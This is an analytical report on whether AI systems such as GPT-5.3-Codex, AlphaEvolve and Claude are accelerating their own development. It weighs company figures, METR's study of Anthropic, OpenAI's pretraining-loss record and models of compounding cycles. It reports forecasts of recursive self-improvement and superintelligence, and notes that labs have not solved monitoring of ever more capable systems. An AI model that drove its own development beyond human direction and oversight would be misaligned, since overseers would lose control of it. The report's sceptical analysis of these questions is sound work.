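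The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the existing one, which experts had designed, and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. If we take the 23 per cent as an increase in speed, these two figures imply how much of the training time the kernel had taken up:

share × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) = 0.01, so share ≈ 0.05

The kernel had taken about a twentieth of the time, so even a large improvement to it could barely shorten the whole run.

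| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex | AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| AI contributed to a later AI | Yes | Yes |
| The help raised capability | Not disclosed | Not directly, as it saved training time |
| AI chose what to improve | No | No |
| The loop ran without people driving each step | No | Only within one search |
| The better model made larger improvements | Nothing published at launch | Not shown |

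AlphaEvolve did only one of the many kinds of work that OpenAI credited to Codex. It needs a score that a computer can calculate, so it could not have searched a run's logs for anything odd or built an application to compare two models. But Google DeepMind described the change, the rule it replaced and the effect on training, while OpenAI's post includes none of these details.

The 1 per cent saving in training time makes Gemini more capable only if Google uses the saved time for more training or experiments. DeepMind called the gains from this feedback moderate and said each round took months, since AlphaEvolve benefits only when a new Gemini model arrives. But Gemini was already helping to train later versions of itself in 2025. OpenAI claimed only that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its own models to have such a role.

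### How people interpreted the release

On the day GPT-5.3-Codex came out, policy analyst Dean Ball published *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* in Hyperdimensional. He argues that AI research is mostly a grinding search for small gains in efficiency, and that much of this is software engineering. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, 800 of whom look for ways to improve current methods while 200 investigate new ones. Agents could take over much of the work of the 800 and test the ideas of the 200 much faster.

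How much automating AI research would achieve depends on how many gains are left to find. Ball starts from an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a laboratory's own research improves efficiency by about 400 per cent a year. If gains grew in line with the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would bring 4,000 per cent, which Ball thinks unlikely. If people were already finding most of the practical gains, automation might bring 800 per cent, or only 480. He also concedes that models often fail completely at coming up with interesting hypotheses.

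A week later, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball quoted OpenAI's account of how it had used Codex and wrote, "These are the early stages." He expected much more automation within a year. In his cautious scenario, noticeably better models would arrive every one or two months. In his most extreme scenario, AI would become much smarter than people within a few months to two years after automated research began in earnest.

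Ball wrote that OpenAI had "demonstrated" automated research to some extent. That word is too strong, since OpenAI only described it, but his argument depends little on the launch post. He was predicting where the practice would lead, and he thought policymakers should prepare because nobody knew what the outcome would be.

A reader from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects an intelligence explosion, replied to Ball's essay that the explosion was not happening yet. The group estimated that current AI sped up research by less than 50 per cent overall, because AI could do only some parts of the work. The group expected the explosion at around the time AI could do all of the work.

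Others thought the loop was already under way. In his essay "Something Big Is Happening", the entrepreneur Matt Shumer quoted OpenAI's claim that the model was "instrumental in creating itself". According to *AI's self-improvement loop means each generation builds the next one faster*, a set of notes on the essay, he reasoned that each generation helps build a smarter one, which builds the next one faster. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12* said that "the intelligence explosion has begun". OpenAI's post supports the first step of Shumer's reasoning, that one model helped build another, but contains no evidence that this help made the new model smarter or that the new model would build its successor faster.

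The economist Tyler Cowen based a forecast on a similar idea in Marginal Revolution's *Recursive self-improvement from AI models* (2026). He noted that OpenAI had released a much better Codex model in less than two months, which would allow four big updates a year. If AI did more of the work each time, he suggested, updates might soon come monthly and the pace of improvement could rise five- to tenfold. The gap between two releases is weak evidence for such a forecast, and Cowen himself listed things that would slow the process, including human guidance, safety testing, legal approval, marketing, and energy and computing costs.

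In Futurism's *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, Landymore asked whether this was the long-awaited sign of recursive self-improvement and answered, "Not quite." In his view, the model had helped human coders with some of their tasks, which was perhaps impressive but far from AI that builds new models by itself. He was right about who chose and directed the work. But his description could also apply to an agent that helps a bank's programmers, and the bank's software doesn't make the agent any better. OpenAI's training code might, so OpenAI's use of Codex may be part of a feedback loop, though nobody has shown that the loop gains strength.

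### Data, computing power and judgement

The doubts became more specific after Anthropic's June report. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected several. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, named data and computing power as bottlenecks. Arun Rao of the University of California, Los Angeles, expected recursive self-improvement to take longer than Anthropic did. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, thought the report contained some marketing and a lot of sincere belief.

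Barnett's bottlenecks would slow even an AI that could design the next model in an afternoon. If each model took eight weeks to train, the AI would still get through only six or seven rounds a year. It could shorten the training by finding more efficient methods, but testing those also takes chips. As for data, Ball gives the example of a robot learning physical work. If that requires new recordings of how people see and handle things, an AI can't produce them by writing code.

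Zitong Yang, who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March, gave Der Spiegel two other reasons for doubt shortly before he joined OpenAI. He said that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that AI is not good enough at judging its own results (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*). If an AI can't tell whether a change has helped, the loop may stop after the first round. That would explain why AlphaEvolve worked well on kernels, where a computer can time each version. The shortcomings of OpenAI's text-matching rules show that there is no comparable way to measure whether a model has understood what a user wanted.

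The same article quotes a more optimistic researcher, Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, who gives self-improving AI a chance of about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune has a financial interest in the idea because he co-founded a company to build such a system, which has raised more than $650 million. But even his odds imply that self-improving AI did not exist in July 2026.

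In response to the objection about judgement, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between, it says, comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is already good at. Anthropic adds that even if people always had to set the direction, each of them could direct far more work than before.

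Anthropic also presented evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had turned out, compared the answer with what the researcher had done. It rated the suggestion from Anthropic's best model as better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

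Those moments were chosen because the researcher could have done better. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude seems to be a useful second opinion when a researcher is going wrong, but replacing good researchers with it would make most of these decisions worse.

A separate Anthropic experiment came closer to a closed loop than anything OpenAI described in February. Agents received an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and designed all the experiments themselves. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000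 of computing. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

### Pachocki's expectation

Pachocki went further in September than OpenAI had in June. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, and that the systems of the next few years would increasingly drive their own development. He did not publish those results, and his essay is about the future and doesn't mention GPT-5.3-Codex, so it doesn't show what happened with that model.

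OpenAI was working towards RSI on purpose. Pachocki wrote that the company aimed its research at RSI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier, although he did not think researchers collectively should greatly speed up the field. He wanted people to remain part of the process, so the RSI he hoped for might never be fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense. He also believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

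## Has each model made the next one come faster?

A model that speeds up the next release is useful, but the gains compound only if the new model speeds up the release after that by even more.

Suppose a company takes 60 days to develop a model, and that model helps staff finish the next one in 48 days. If later models help exactly as much as the first, every further cycle also takes 48 days, so development speeds up only once. If each cycle instead takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, the third takes about 38 days and the fourth about 31.

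| Cycle | One gain: length | One gain: total | Compounding: length | Compounding: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 days | 60 | 60 days | 60 |
| 2 | 48 days | 108 | 48 days | 108 |
| 3 | 48 days | 156 | 38 days | 146 |
| 6 | 48 days | 300 | 20 days | 221 |
| 20 | 48 days | 972 | 21 hours | 297 |

The compounding cycles, however many there are, all fit within a fixed period:

total time = 60 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 300 days

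The first two rows are identical, so we can't tell from a single faster release which company we are looking at. The third cycle differs by only ten days, and a delayed safety test could hide that difference. Any evidence of compounding therefore has to come from after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex.

No real company could develop a model in 21 hours, so the cycles can't keep shortening at this rate. The problems may get harder. If each model makes work go 1.25 times as fast but its successor takes 25 per cent more work, every cycle lasts 60 days. A fixed supply of chips also limits how short a cycle can get. If 30 of the 60 days are spent on a training run that agents can't shorten, and the rest shrinks by a fifth each time, the cycles take 60, 54 and 49 days and never fall below 30. Extra chips don't always help, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. Three ten-day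 experiments, each designed from the results of the last, take a month however many chips are available.

The time between releases is a poor measure of whether each model sped up the next, as it was for GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the evidence since February is about how much researchers get done or how fast models improve.

### What OpenAI recorded in its research organisation

OpenAI published its fullest account, *Research acceleration*, on 6 September. The company collected and analysed all the data itself. In the post, "researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

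Like the token counts in OpenAI's June usage study, some of the figures show how much people used agents but not what they gained from it. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Until June, agents across the organisation ran for less time in total than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for three times as long as people worked.

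The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of research. In August it reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with the adoption of Codex, but also that its computing power had grown significantly. A researcher with twice as many chips could run twice as many experiments without an agent's help.

The post's most persuasive evidence is that researchers asked their colleagues for help less often. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where people were asking those questions instead. Staff said that agents were especially good at troubleshooting research infrastructure,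 the kind of work OpenAI had credited to Codex in February. Better documentation or more reliable systems could also explain some of the decline.

An AI classifier also judged whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. OpenAI later reported that agents' unaided success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours had risen from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Better models probably explain much of the improvement, but researchers also learned which tasks to hand over and how to describe them. The September analysis also left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

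OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

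OpenAI did not expect research as a whole to speed up as much as these measures. It wrote that as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate fill more of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit. Chips seem to have been scarce already in August. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it analysed fell by 59 per cent. Allocation to other models rose by 17 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the drop. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips, and an agent that proposes more experiments is less valuable when chips are short.

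OpenAI said it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. It also said that it can't assume safety work will keep up with capabilities, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. It said it would slow or stop development if it could not make a system safe enough.

OpenAI didn't say in the post how long each of its models took to develop. Its figures are good evidence that researchers worked differently in August than in January, but they don't show whether the time between models was shrinking.

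### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic had published its own figures in June. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much output with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. Human code review had also become a bottleneck.

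Thomas Kwa of METR worked out how much research the extra code might represent. Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI helps with nothing else:

researcher's output = (code multiple)^0.5 = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times

This formula treats code and other work as partial substitutes. The answer barely changes if they are easier or harder to substitute, as long as the eightfold rise is in useful code. If they were poor substitutes, researchers would spend less of their time coding as it got faster, so coding must have become more than eight times as fast to produce eight times as much code. That speedup would have freed a lot of time for other work.

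Research also needs chips. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If researchers produce 2.8 times as much but have the same chips as before, research moves only 1.8 times as fast. The table applies the same formulas to Kwa's figures for Anthropic's code per person in the two previous quarters. The last column shows how long a cycle that would once have taken 60 days takes at each pace.

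| Period | Code per person | Researcher's output | Pace of research | A 60-day cycle takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 days |
| October–December 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 47 days |
| January–March 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 37 days |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 34 days |

The first two reductions are each about a fifth, as in the compounding example, but the third is under a tenth. Anthropic's staff already had Mythos Preview in the first quarter, so the third reduction may reflect staff using that model more rather than getting a better one. The cycle lengths are hypothetical, because they follow from the code figures only if every line is as useful as one written by hand.

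Anthropic's code output has probably grown more than the useful work its researchers get done. In METR's first trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in output is only about 4.4-fold. AI also helps less with the most important code, and after adjusting for that, Kwa puts researchers' gain at 1.8 to 2.1 times. Some of the code may also be barely useful, such as a program that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

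Anthropic also gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. This measure doesn't depend on counting lines. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

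Here each model clearly did better than earlier ones at one part of AI development, which a compounding loop requires. However, Anthropic cautioned that the gains depend on how inefficient the starting code is and don't represent real savings in training. Production code that experts have already optimised has less room for improvement.

Anthropic also cites the length of software tasks that models can complete, which it says has been doubling every four months, down from every seven. Its three examples don't show this acceleration. The length rose from four minutes with Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half with Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, or about 4.5 doublings. It then rose to 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 the following year, or three doublings. Three models are too few to establish a trend in either direction, and Opus 3 may have been unusually weak at these tasks.

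### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

METR tried to measure directly how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens for the work but no other payment.

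METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and when METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

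METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for roughly 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR said this estimate was substantially uncertain and that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

More computing power is another possible explanation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the result. But a company also uses chips to test ideas before it trains the final model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI let Anthropic's researchers test more ideas, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips for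 experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling both the researchers' output and the chips doubles the pace, but doubling the researchers' output alone multiplies it by only 1.46. After counting the extra chips, Tadepalli attributes less than 50 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

This calculation relies on Anthropic's incentives rather than a published record of its chips. It also depends on how one defines AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made researchers more productive, one could credit AI with starting the whole increase, though the increase would still have stopped at 1.46 times without the chips.

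Better models can also bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips used to develop their successors. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Each model can therefore speed up the next even if no model does any research, so a faster pace alone doesn't prove self-improvement.

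New methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures after 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. The first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, when Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code, so AI agents can't have contributed much to that acceleration.

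Outsiders can't easily decide between these explanations because Anthropic held the data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could speed up other developers. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

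Anthropic's own public estimate in August had been lower, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version of that report that was less certain, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress dramatically accelerated by AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had apparently already crossed it.

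Even if the doubling were well established, it would not show whether the gains compound. METR compared the periods before and after October 2025, so its estimate is consistent with either a single lasting speedup or continuing acceleration. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection leads to superintelligence within a year, though the evidence for compounding is much weaker than the evidence for the doubling.

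### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November, OpenAI published a measurement that covers nearly four years of its models. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that one takes the probability the model gave to each correct token and averages the negative logarithms:

loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

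A model that gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 per cent has a loss of (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. 虎嗅网 reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on OpenAI's test, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40 per cent for the correct token. An unreleased model has reached 0.732, or 48 per cent, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

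The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which it held back from training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the published results for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose by about 2 per cent of its value each year before the change and by 17 per cent afterwards.

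Loss measures only pretraining, so this does not show that AI progress became seven times faster. Most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages such as reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. The ratio is large partly because the starting rate was so low.

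That slow start suggests an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI. In the post *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and could apply two years of ordinary human research to many more chips. As support, gw cites Greg Brockman's description of a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

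Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A company that missed two years of such growth and then caught up would increase its training compute 25-fold at once, and its loss would fall abruptly. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so we can't use it to confirm or rule this out. Raschka would have liked to see loss plotted against training compute. If newer models had a lower loss than older methods would have achieved with the same compute, better methods would have to be part of the reason, but we still wouldn't know whether people or agents had found them.

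There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, which affects the average loss per token. If a model's total loss on a file is 270, the average is 0.90 when the file is split into 300 tokens but 0.96 when it is split into 280. A switch to longer tokens could therefore have hidden some progress in 2024 and made the later fall look more sudden. It would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed its tokens again. Newer models may also have seen more of OpenAI's other code in training, which would make this test easier.

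The fit by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham has one bend followed by a straight line. Taken literally, that is a single increase in speed, but there are too few models after February to tell a new straight line from a curve that keeps steepening. OpenAI does not claim that the steepening has already happened. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to propose loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Liberty Times (自由時報) reports his warning that AI could greatly speed up the development of new models as early as 2027.

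### Can any of this be traced to GPT-5.3-Codex?

Neither Anthropic's figures nor METR's study of the company can be. Both concern work that Anthropic's staff did mainly with Claude.

The bend in OpenAI's loss record falls in the month when GPT-5.3-Codex came out, but this doesn't show that the model caused it. Mowshowitz dates the improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3. A model has to finish pretraining before reinforcement learning can turn it into a capable coding agent, so if GPT-5.3-Codex was built on the improved base model, which OpenAI has not said, it can't have caused the improvement. It could have helped with the pretraining of later models. 虎嗅网 reports OpenAI as saying that Codex contributed to insights about pretraining, but does not specify which model Codex was running.

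The September post has the same gap because it groups all the models OpenAI's researchers used from January to August as "coding agents". In that time they moved from GPT-5.2-Codex through GPT-5.3-Codex to several later models. The office hours may have emptied partly because of GPT-5.3-Codex, or mostly because of its successors. By July OpenAI was crediting a specific model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with measured savings, but those were in serving, not in the time it took to build the next model.

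OpenAI could partly answer this question with records it probably has. If its logs record which model ran each session, it could compare the success rates of GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex on similar research tasks in the weeks around the switch. Showing that any difference in success rates made GPT-5.4 arrive sooner would be a larger step.
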